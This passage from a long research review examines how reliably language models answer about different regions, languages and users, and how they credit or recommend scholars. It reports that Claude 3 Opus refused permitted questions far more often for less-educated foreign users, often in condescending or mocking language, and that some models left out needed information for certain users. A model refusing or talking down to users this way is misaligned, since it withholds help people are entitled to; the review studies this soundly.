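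Averaging also gives a developer who wants a higher overall score more reason to improve the well-covered regions than to close the gap. Raising the other regions from 50% to 90% would add 2 points to the overall score, while raising the well-covered regions from 90% to 93% would add 2.85. Reporting regional scores separately would show the gap, but a test of 1,000 questions would have only 50 about the other regions, so the 50% score for those regions would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

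Some real tests are similarly lopsided. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall lists of facts, North America accounts for 78% of the questions. Models do worst on Africa and Asia, but this hardly affects the overall score.

Even when every question is about the right place, a test can miss a gap because of the subjects it covers. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries. It answered 96% of the questions on culture and 98% of those on politics correctly, but only 26% of those on official statistics. A test of capitals, leaders and landmarks would have made its knowledge of Africa look almost perfect. Part of this difference is probably not specific to Africa, since models also do worse on figures than on famous landmarks elsewhere.

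Model rankings can also change with the questions. Chen and colleagues found that a Qwen model ranked second on both SimpleQA and a Chinese version of it, but eighth on their locally sourced questions. A school in Thailand that chose a chatbot by its SimpleQA score could easily pick the wrong one.

### Which stage matters most

No study has varied tuning, retrieval and testing on the same questions, so the evidence doesn't yet show which matters most. Retrieval probably matters most for whether a user gets the right answer about a poorly covered place, because it can supply facts the model never learned. When the search fails, tuning probably matters more for whether the user gets an invented answer or an admission of ignorance. Testing has only an indirect effect, and nobody has measured its size.

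To help locate the failures in retrieval, researchers could give a model the local page that contains the answer, and compare its response with the one it gives when it has to find the page itself. If the model answers correctly only when given the page, the search is at fault. If it fails even with the page, a better index won't be enough.

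## How uneven is reliability between places, languages and users?

Language models are less reliable about some places, in some languages and for some users, but these gaps don't simply separate the Global North from the Global South. Several of the largest gaps were in models now about two years old, and newer tests of how models treat different users mostly find smaller effects. The size of a gap also depends on what researchers count as a failure.

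### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right, but one abstains on 25% and gets 5% wrong, while the other never abstains and gets 30% wrong. They would score the same on a test that reports only accuracy. But when the first model gives an answer, it is wrong only about 7% of the time (5 out of 75), compared with 30% for the second. Most people would be better off with the first model, because when it abstains they at least know to look elsewhere.

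Accuracy can also hide a difference in how reliable one model is about two countries. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly for both France and Bolivia. If it mostly abstains on the remaining questions about France but invents answers to the remaining ones about Bolivia, accuracy alone will show no gap. A gap in accuracy can also widen while people become better informed. A model trained to abstain when its confidence is low will probably abstain most on the places where its answers are least reliable. It will lose a few correct guesses about those places, but it will also make many fewer errors.

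Even a test that separates errors from abstentions can show a false gap or hide a real one:

- The questions about one place may simply be harder.
- The reference answers may be worse for some places. If a country's official figure is out of date, the test will mark a better figure wrong.
- A translator may get a name wrong, so that a model fails a question it could have answered in the original language.

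### Comparing continents

*ListQA* is mostly about North America, but it also includes a recent comparison between continents. Its 9,045 questions each have a list of three to ten facts as the answer, such as the awards a film's stunts were nominated for. The F1 score combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model gives. If the correct list has four items and a model gives five, three of them correct, 60% of its items are correct, it has found 75% of the correct items, and its F1 score is 67%.

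Across model families and sizes, models did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia. Most models scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States, which doesn't fit a simple North–South divide.

*ListQA* attributes the pattern to uneven coverage in the training data. That is plausible, but the questions about different continents don't match in subject or difficulty. Every model did better on timeless facts than on facts tied to particular years, and every model scored highest on travel and lowest on lifestyle. If more of the African questions were tied to particular years and more of the South American ones were about travel, that alone would produce a gap. South America also had few questions, so its high score may largely reflect which tables the question writers happened to choose.

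Incomplete reference answers could also lower the scores for Africa. The question writers took each list from a single Wikipedia table, and if tables about African subjects are less complete, models will lose marks for correct items that the table omits. A model also scores zero whether it declines to answer or invents the whole list, so we can't tell from the scores whether models give false information about Africa more often or just give less information.

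Another of the test's experiments could help explain the African gap. When the researchers gave models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. Both models could usually produce the list once they had the page, so their earlier failures came mostly from missing knowledge. The published results don't break this experiment down by continent. If the African gap disappeared when models had the page, missing knowledge would be a much better explanation for it than harder questions.

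### The same legal problem in three cities

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, dealt with question difficulty more directly by asking about the same problems in different places. They took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, removed local terms such as "DMV", and asked three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) how the law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers then looked up each provision and checked the summary.

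The table gives the share of responses with a hallucination, meaning that the summary didn't accurately describe the provision cited.

| Area of law | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| All areas | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All areas, major errors only | 24% | 37% | 46% |

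Responses about Sydney had almost twice as many major errors as those about Los Angeles, and major errors matter most to someone with a legal problem. In one minor error, a model correctly told a tenant in Los Angeles that the landlord had 21 days to return a deposit, but cited a neighbouring subsection. This would hardly have hurt the tenant. In a major error about Sydney, a model answered a question about what happens when a defendant flees before trial by citing an irrelevant section about parole.

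All three cities are rich and English-speaking, so neither the Global South nor low-resource languages explain this gap. The gap also seems to depend on how widely a law applies. Australia's main employment statute covers the whole country, and models did about as well on employment law in Sydney as in Los Angeles. But tenancy law differs between states, and models got the New South Wales tenancy act wrong all 32 times they cited it. Curran and colleagues suggest that more people write online about the laws of large jurisdictions, and that error rates may be higher in much smaller ones.

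The same problems may still be harder to answer for London than for Los Angeles, though. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles but 78 for London. The right section is probably easier to find among fewer laws. The original posts may also describe problems that are more typical of American life. I still expect a real gap after allowing for both, because the difference in major errors is so large, but newer models with web search may have narrowed it.

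### When Africa scores higher than Europe

Two audits of models' answers about AI in different countries show how much the choice of questions matters. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with eight questions about each of 213 countries and territories, on subjects such as private investment in AI and the number of AI patents. Of the responses, 44.0% were statements that the model lacked the information, and only 11.4% gave a number. Ten of the 30 places with the highest refusal rates were in sub-Saharan Africa and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean.

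Hung treats these refusals as evidence that the model excludes the Global South. But the questions were about figures from 2025, and Meta had released the model in 2024, so "I don't know" was the right response for every country. Any number the model gave had to be a guess, and the audit didn't check whether the guesses were close. The countries with the highest "knowledge rates", including Australia, Laos and Madagascar, may just be the ones for which the model guessed most often. Eight questions are also too few to rank a country reliably. Angola, for example, is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numerical answers.

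A second audit fixed the problem with dates. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked four much larger models for figures from 2010 to 2023 and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the recorded value. The models, whose weights anyone can download, were Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Their answers were correct 35.1% of the time for Africa, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia, 24.4% for Europe and 23.5% for Oceania.

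The reversal doesn't show that these models know Africa better than Europe. Hung gives two reasons for it, and one is that a 10% margin favours countries with small values. In Hung's example, a guess of 40 publications would count as correct for a country with 44, while a guess of 12,000 would count as wrong for a country with 15,000. This isn't a good argument, since the first guess is off by 9% and the second by 20%. A better argument would be that many poorer countries have a value of zero on some measures, such as the number of AI laws passed, and zero is easy to guess.

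The other reason, that the records cover different questions for different countries, is more convincing. Figures on the computing power used to train AI models exist for only 22 countries, mostly rich ones, and the models tested almost never got these figures right. Surveys of security breaches in businesses cover 36 countries, mostly in Europe.

This effect could be large. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of easy questions and 2% of hard ones, regardless of the continent. If half the questions about Europe are hard but only a tenth of those about Africa are, the model will score 26% on Europe and 45% on Africa solely because the questions differ in difficulty. Hung adjusted for the broad theme of each question, but this doesn't remove the problem because a theme can contain both easy and hard measures.

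All four models abstained on less than 0.1% of questions, although more than 70% of their answers were wrong. Someone who asked them about Malawi or Germany would have had almost no sign of when to check another source. The models were wrong more often when asked directly for a figure (75.9%) than when asked to compare a country with its region (67.0%).

### Norms, monuments and wars

More recent models have also been more accurate about some regions than others on questions with less precise answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' predictions about everyday norms with data from many societies. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between its predictions and the data within a society was 0.91 in the region where it did best and 0.79 where it did worst (1 would be a perfect match). GPT-5.4 ranged from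 0.86 to 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.87 to 0.76.

These gaps are fairly modest, and their size depends on the measure. GPT-5.4's average error was almost the same in all four regions, between 0.91 and 0.94 points, but its general tendency to rate too high or too low masked a regional difference. When the researchers removed that tendency, the error ranged from 0.66 to 0.81.

Tests of facts about countries also suggest that models are not always most accurate about the West. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nine countries. The questions covered the locations of national parks and UNESCO monuments, the dates when wars began and the birth years of leaders. Averaged over seven languages, models sometimes did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight,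 got nearly 80% right for each of the United States, China and India.

All eight models are old, and most were small. The questions cover famous facts about nine large countries, none of them in Africa or South America. India has more than a billion people and a lot of English-language text, so a good score on questions about its monuments is weak evidence of how well models do on Malawi. Still, the result suggests that a country's prominence in the training data matters more than whether it belongs to the Global North.

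### The same facts in different languages

A model can be accurate about India and still do badly in Hindi. Tanwar and colleagues translated every question into all seven languages. These are GPT-4's scores in five of them, averaged over the nine countries. Guessing would give 25%.

| Subject | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 96% | 96% | 88% | 92% | 81% |
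| National parks | 97% | 94% | 83% | 75% | 60% |
| Wars | 74% | 69% | 58% | 60% | 59% |
| Leaders | 62% | 63% | 47% | 48% | 48% |

Models often did better in English than in the main language of the country they were asked about. Someone asking in Hindi about an Indian national park could get a worse answer than a tourist asking about the same park in English. This gap in reliability between users would persist even if the model had learned everything about the park.

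Tanwar and colleagues also measured how much of each model's knowledge was available in all seven languages. When GPT-4 got a fact right in at least one language, it got it right in all seven 63% of the time for monuments, 47% for wars, 44% for national parks and 28% for leaders. Most of the other models were below 10% on most subjects. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that translating their locally sourced questions into English helped almost as much as a web search.

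Translation could explain part of the gap. The researchers used GPT-4 to translate names and answer options, and a park's official Chinese name may differ from the translation. Language experts rated the translated questions 4.55 out of 5 on average for grammar, fluency and coherence, but they might not have caught a wrong name. I suspect the names are partly responsible because the fall on national parks, from 97% in English to 60% in Chinese, is much larger than the fall on monuments.

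Models can also lose points for not following the answer format. Llama 3 8B located 89% of monuments correctly in German but only 59% in English, the language that dominates its training data. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the lower English score. Llama 2 7B scored 4% on monuments in Hindi, far worse than guessing, so it must usually have failed to select an option.

### Are the language gaps closing?

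Stronger models in the same test generally had smaller gaps. For monuments, Llama 2 7B's average score was 42 points higher in the four Western languages than in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The gap was 16 points for Llama 3 8B and 5 points for GPT-4.

But improvement can widen a gap between languages before narrowing it. Llama 2 7B was poor at giving leaders' birth years in every language, and its gap was 17 points. Llama 3 8B improved much more in the Western languages than in the others, so the gap grew to 36 points. GPT-4's gap was 13 points. There is little room for a difference between two languages when a model is close to guessing in both or gets nearly everything right in both. The largest gaps should therefore appear on facts that models have recently learned in English. For current models, those are likely to be local and obscure facts rather than the locations of famous monuments.

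This makes it risky to extend the encouraging trend to languages with much less text. Hindi, Japanese and Chinese each have hundreds of millions of speakers or a very large web presence, unlike Yorùbá and Quechua. Burkert and colleagues found that low-resource languages are catching up in translation, so people who can't read English can at least get an English answer translated. That finding doesn't show that a model will recall the same facts when asked in Yorùbá. The poor results in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá came from a small model, so they don't show how large the gap is for the best current models.

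To test this well, researchers would ask the newest models the same locally checked questions in English and in several African and Indigenous languages, with native speakers writing each version. They would also need to count errors and abstentions separately.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Two people can ask the same question in the same language and get different answers because of what the model has been told about them. The best-known evidence is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The MIT News article *Study* called these models state-of-the-art when the researchers presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but they were well behind the best models by then.

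The researchers put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, level of English and country of origin. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Another described Alexei, who comes from a Russian village, writes broken English, had little schooling and likes fishing and old cars. The test used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

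One experiment measured the share of correct answers using pairs of biographies that described the same hobbies in similar language and differed only in education.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
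| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |

Claude's SciQ score fell by about 25 points when users were both Iranian and less educated. Less education lowered the score by only about 2 points among Americans, and coming from Iran made almost no difference among educated users. An audit that tested education only among Americans and nationality only among educated users would have missed most of this drop.

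The other two models didn't show the same pattern. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, though some other biographies of less educated users lowered its SciQ score by two or three points. Llama 3's SciQ score fell sharply with all four biographies, including the educated American's, but didn't fall with six biographies of PhD students in another experiment. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 scored highest with the less educated Iranian's biography. For this model, the wording of a biography may matter as much as the education or nationality it describes.

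The effect of country of origin was also mixed. The experiment with PhD students used biographies adapted from those of real students from the United States, Iran and China. With no biography, Claude scored 78% on TruthfulQA. It scored lower for the Iranian students (76% for the man and 72% for the woman) and higher for the Chinese students (82% and 81%). Averaged across countries, it also did significantly worse for women than for men.

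### Refusals and condescension

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and Llama 3 refused questions from less educated foreigners slightly less often than questions with no biography.

Some of Claude's refusals are hard to defend. When a man from a Russian village asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him that the question was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

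These responses may have more than one cause. In some, Claude seems to be speaking as the villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It may have treated the biography as a character to play and answered as it expected that character to. Other responses talk down to the user. One correctly tells Alexei, in broken English, that the answer is a bar graph. If the researchers counted that response as a refusal because it didn't select an option in the usual way, the refusal rate includes some responses that answered the question.

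Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves like this, and that their invented biographies were caricatures that may exaggerate the effect. But they point out that chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model may have a biography of someone who never wrote one. They tested only English. I think the study is good evidence that a widely used model could treat people very differently because of such details, but not of how often this happened to real users or how current models behave.

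### Newer tests of the same idea

*Remembered as Brief* (2026), the test closest to a chatbot's memory feature, found smaller effects. It added one remembered line about the user, such as that they spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia, and measured how often the answer left out information the user needed for a decision. The nurse in the earlier example received such an answer, which omitted an exception for pregnant patients.

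Such a line raised the rate of missing information most for Gemini, by 8 percentage points when the user had English as a second language and by 7 points when the user had dyslexia. The researchers had predicted increases of at least 10 points for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

*Remembered as Brief* concludes that identity alone barely makes models withhold information, which is a little too strong for Gemini. Gemini left out important information in about 16% of answers when it had no memory of the user, and the 8-point increase would raise that by about half. The interval around the increase runs from 1 to 15 points, so the true effect could be larger than the predicted 10.

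Stored preferences had a much larger effect. With a stored preference, Gemini's rate of missing information rose from 16% to 64%. Even a long memory without that preference raised it to 40%. This could produce unequal results without prejudice about identity. If people who find English difficult ask for short answers more often, and the chatbot stores that preference, they will miss more exceptions and warnings. They may not realise that a request they made about one recipe is still shortening the answers they get about their medicine.

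Other tests suggest that models change some parts of an answer more readily than others. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that stating an identity changed the length of answers and the choice of pronouns in five open-weight models, but didn't weaken safety warnings. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model for career advice on behalf of eight groups that differed in age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused any request, although the tone varied. With only 30 requests per group, the study could easily have missed a refusal rate of several percent. Career advice is also less likely to prompt a refusal than questions about anatomy or nuclear power.

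A user's location can affect a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the request. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested five models on 100 requests that had nothing to do with geography, setting the user's location to each of 193 countries in turn. Without a location, the models almost never mentioned the country. When a short profile before the request included the location, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of responses and Gemini 3 Flash in 17.2%. A smaller model wrote about the tide in Kiribati when a user there asked for a metaphor about time.

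That example shows that recent models use details from a profile without being asked. They would have to do this before such details could change the facts people receive. The example itself is harmless, and some users would probably like a local reference. Col and Chan didn't measure accuracy.

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give different users the same facts. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, using 100 invented American personas with different ages, jobs and education. The answers' average similarity in meaning was 0.86, where 1 is identical. Individual models ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, and Grok-4 was the most consistent.

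These scores measure how similar the answers are, not how accurate or useful they are. A model could score 1 by giving everyone the same five false statements, and could score lower by giving a farmer and a nurse different facts that were all true and relevant to their work. Answers also vary by chance when the same person asks twice, so Banyas and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times for a single invented person. Only variation beyond that baseline can count as an effect of who is asking.

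In all of these tests, researchers tell the model something about the user or invent a user. Real people more often reveal their background through spelling, grammar, dialect and what they think to ask. A nurse who is unsure of her English may leave out a detail that a fluent colleague would include, and get a worse answer even if the model treats them both the same way. To measure that gap, researchers would need questions that people with different levels of schooling and English wrote in their own words, and an expert to check the answers without knowing who had asked.

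## Whose work does a model credit, recommend and approve?

A model's uneven reliability can harm the people it writes about as well as its users. Someone might ask a chatbot who wrote a sentence, which physicists to invite to a conference or whether a manuscript deserves publication. Each answer affects who gets credit or opportunities, so tests of such answers are the most direct evidence on gatekeeping.

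A model may recommend one scholar more often than another because she is more prominent, or because of her name, country or university. If she has three times as many citations and the model recommends her three times as often, its recommendations match the difference in prominence. If it recommends her nine times as often, it amplifies that difference. If the two scholars have equally many citations and the model still recommends one of them twice as often, prominence can't be the reason. Even a model whose recommendations matched prominence exactly would pass on any unfairness in how scholars became prominent.

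### Who wrote this sentence?

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models credit quotations to the right author. They started from a collection of 500,000 quotations whose authors were 82% White and 64% male. The White men typically had about three times as many Google search results for their names as the Black women, so a simple comparison would not have separated the effect of race from that of fame.

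To avoid this, they matched authors from different groups who had similar numbers of search results. The resulting test, AttriBench, has two sets of quotations. The first has 7,964, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The second has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

When asked directly to name the author, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right on only about 25% to 27% of the first set, and the other nine models did worse. The top two models each scored about 10 percentage points higher on White men than on any other group. If the other three groups scored about the same as each other, that would be roughly 34% for White men and 24% for everyone else. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate on White authors as on Asian authors, and nine were at least twice as accurate on White authors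 as on Latino authors.

Across the four groups, GPT-5.1 gave the right name for about 27% of the quotations and no name for about 13%, so it credited the wrong person for about 60%. It gave no name more often for quotations by Black women (16%) than for those by White men (9%), and it gave the right name less often.

### When a model leaves the author out

People often ask about a quotation without asking who wrote it. Berman and colleagues therefore also asked the models to summarise briefly the context in which each quotation was written. An accurate summary can still deprive the author of credit by leaving her out. Berman and colleagues call this "suppression", which suggests an intention to hide someone, but their measure only counts omissions. In one case, GPT-5.1 named Alice Walker when asked who had written a quotation but left her out of its summary.

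They repeated the experiment with the source supplied. Along with each quotation, the models received its author's name and four similar quotations with their authors. The table gives suppression rates for three of the models.

| Model | Source supplied? | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
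| Kimi-K2.5 | No | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

When given no source, the 11 models omitted the author's name, on average, 15 percentage points more often for Black women than for White men. Some of these omissions must have occurred because the model didn't recognise the author. Supplying the source reduced GPT-5.1's gap from 17 points to 0.3, which suggests that its unequal summaries came mostly from failing to recognise some authors' words, and much less from a tendency to leave certain people out.

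By contrast, giving Llama 4 Maverick a source shrank its gap only from 13 points to 10.5. In relative terms the gap grew, from 1.4 times as many omissions for Black women to 1.7 times. Ignorance can't explain this, because the model had been given the name. GPT-5.1 also kept part of its gap for Asian authors, omitting them 17 points more often than White authors without a source and 8 points more often with one.

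The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because Berman and colleagues also counted a wrong name as suppression when a source was supplied. GPT-5.1 was also tested on only 1,200 quotations in that condition, so the test could have missed a gap of a few points. The software that looked for names might have missed an Asian name with its parts reversed or an unusual spelling, although it was right in 99% of the 1,000 decisions that were checked.

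### Did the test really hold fame equal?

The 10-point advantage for White men could still reflect prominence if search results are a poor measure of fame. A search counts every page that contains a name, including pages about other people with that name. An author with a common name will therefore look more famous than she is, and the matching would pair her with someone who really is that well known.

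Berman and colleagues also counted how often each author's name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The counts correlated closely with the search results (0.85 for the first set and 0.77 for the second). This makes it less likely that a quirk of Google's search produced the finding, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared names, since Dolma also includes other people with the same names.

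In a second, more useful check, they took 3,188 quotations by Black and White authors and searched for pages containing both the author's name and the exact quotation. Black women had slightly more such pages than White men, and White women had slightly fewer. So the models' advantage for White men over Black women probably doesn't come from how often the web connects authors with their words. They didn't run this check for Asian and Latino authors, so differences in prominence remain a more plausible explanation for those authors' lower scores.

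The race labels are another possible weakness. Two language models assigned between 72% and 98% of them, depending on the group, and the researchers dropped authors the models disagreed about. But they checked 200 authors by hand and found the wrong race or gender recorded for only two, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The size of the gap users would see today is less certain. The researchers switched reasoning off for every model except GPT-OSS-120B, which they set to its lowest level, and the models couldn't search in the main test. A chatbot that searches for a well-known quotation will often find its author, and the models named authors almost perfectly when they were given the source and asked directly. AttriBench is therefore good evidence that bias can remain in parametric memory when authors are roughly equally prominent. It provides little evidence about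 the Global South, because its categories are racial and an Asian author might live in California or Karachi.

### Remembering researchers

Most researchers are less famous than the authors in AttriBench. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, tested how well models remember less famous people by asking them to name, without searching the web, the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions. In each discipline and region, half the researchers came from the most-cited quarter and half from the least-cited quarter.

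A score of 1 means roughly that a model listed all the coauthors it could have. Measured against coauthor lists from OpenAlex, a public database of research, DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for little-cited ones. Measured against the shorter lists on Google Scholar, it averaged 0.21 and 0.09. Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller model, also scored 0.35 for little-cited researchers in OpenAlex, so DeepSeek's greater size helped only with already prominent researchers.

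The OpenAlex scores are too high because the researchers compared only surnames and accepted fairly loose matches. OpenAlex also listed an average of 172 coauthors per person, so a model can score well by listing common surnames. When the researchers required nearly exact spelling, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, which makes the ratio larger.

This is good evidence that recall follows prominence. It can't establish amplification, because there is no obvious way to compare a recall score, which can't exceed 1, with a difference in citations.

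When DeepSeek's output was compared with Google Scholar lists, the gap between highly cited and little-cited researchers was not statistically significant in clinical medicine or in sub-Saharan Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may represent little-cited African researchers relatively well. But the gap could also be small because DeepSeek's recall is poor even for highly cited African researchers. In the comparison with OpenAlex, the gap was significant in every region.

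### Recommending papers and scholars

A student new to a field might ask a chatbot which papers to read. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude and GLM, a Chinese model, for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement.

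The models didn't favour men, White scholars or scholars from developed countries more than the comparison lists did. All three models recommended slightly more scholars from developing countries, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tian and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to reduce bias.

This result is encouraging about amplification but not about existing inequality, because the comparison lists were mostly male and a model that matched them reproduced that imbalance. Lists of 50 are also too short to reveal modest differences. Precision was only 15% for GPT-4o, 20% for Claude and 3% for GLM, so most of the recommended papers failed the study's checks, and a student would have had trouble finding some of them.

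The study is also unclear about whether models prefer highly cited papers. Its abstract says the models tended to recommend papers with more citations, but in the results the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the comparison list. The researchers also counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as a false recommendation, which makes the citation counts hard to interpret.

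*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) summarises Algaba and colleagues (2025) as finding a "heightened citation bias" when models generate references. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding because Algaba and colleagues compared the models' suggestions with the references in ordinary papers, while Tian and colleagues compared them with lists of papers chosen largely for being highly cited. A model's suggestions could easily fall between the two, with more citations than a typical reference and fewer than the classics of the field. If so, models give well-known papers more prominence than scientists' own citations do.

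### The same paper under a different name

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether authors' names affect which papers models choose when everything else is equal. For each of 660 recent articles from 22 fields, models chose ten relevant references from lists of 20, 30 or 48 candidates. The candidates were real papers that the article had cited, listed under invented men's or women's names. Each paper appeared under both, so its quality and relevance could not explain a difference in how often models chose men and women.

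GPT-4o chose papers by men more often than papers by women. When men were the minority on a list, it chose their papers about 9% more often than it chose women's papers when women were the minority. The gap was about 11% in the natural sciences and 5% in the social sciences. Claude Sonnet tended to favour whichever gender was in the majority, by about 4%. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference.

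The names in He's experiment were invented, so real differences in prominence can't explain the results. But GPT-4o showed no significant preference when lists had equal numbers of men and women, and a simple preference for men should have appeared there too. Its behaviour seems to depend on the make-up of the list, for reasons the experiment can't identify.

A preference for the majority would amplify existing imbalances, but effects of this size would do so only slightly in a single list. Suppose women wrote 6 of 30 candidate papers, or 20%. If a model chose men's papers 6% more often, which is GPT-4o's average in lists with a male majority, women's share of the chosen papers would fall to 19%.

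He used English names throughout, so the experiment can't show whether models treat a Nigerian or Vietnamese name differently.

### Lists of experts

Journalists and conference organisers look for people as well as papers. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) built LLMScholarBench, a test of how models recommend experts, and used it to study recommendations of physicists. For 31 days from December 2025, they asked 22 models twice a day for lists such as the top 100 physicists, early-career scientists or people similar to a named scholar. They then checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records.

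They measured the representation of groups by diversity, which is highest when a list has equal numbers from each group, and parity, which is highest when the list has the same proportions as the society's authors. If 20% of those authors were women, a list that was 50% women would have perfect gender diversity but a parity score of 0.7 out of 1, while a list that was 10% women would score 0.9 on parity. Parity measures how closely a model's list matches the composition of the profession, but doesn't measure whether that composition is fair.

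Users couldn't easily improve a list without making something else worse:

- Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but more of the names had no match in the records.
- Asking only for women produced the largest fall in accuracy, while asking only for men had little effect.
- Turning on web search, which they tested on two Gemini models, kept accuracy high but reduced diversity of gender and ethnicity.
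- Increasing the randomness of the output changed which names appeared, but the new lists were no more diverse.

Accuracy could fall for lists of women without any prejudice against them. Physics has fewer prominent women than men, so a model listing 100 women has to include more obscure physicists, and it is more likely to invent names once it runs out of well-known ones. The test also overstates the problem, because it counts a real physicist who has never published in the society's journals as an error. That rule probably also penalises physicists in poorer countries, if they publish elsewhere.

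The finding about web search matters more for current chatbots, which often search by default. Search can correct a wrong name, but probably by finding people who already have many pages about them, so more accurate lists could contain a narrower range of people. Older tools for finding experts have a similar weakness. Espín-Noboa and Méndez point out that tools that rank scholars by citations already under-represent early-career researchers and people in the Global South.

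These results concern physicists and may not hold in other subjects or languages. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, a follow-up with the same main title, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) criticise existing audits for concentrating on English and on single disciplines. Their audit covers 43 models and six disciplines, and varies the language and location in the request. They check the recommended names against Semantic Scholar, a research database that may have gaps.

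### Who should receive a scarce resource?

Academics often email each other to ask for paywalled articles or unpublished datasets. In an earlier experiment with real academics, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive an article than people with German names. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, examined what might happen if professors let language models handle such requests.

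AlDahoul and colleagues at first found no bias. When a model received one request at a time, it approved every one, wherever the sender came from. They then had a model play a professor who could give an article, a dataset or their own CV to only one of two people of the same academic status but from different countries. They tested 2,560 pairs of countries, each with one from the Global North and one from the Global South, and presented every pair in both orders.

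The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South. The last column estimates this rate for two countries with the same income per person. A rate of 50% would mean no preference.

| Model | Chose Global South | Estimate at equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
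| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

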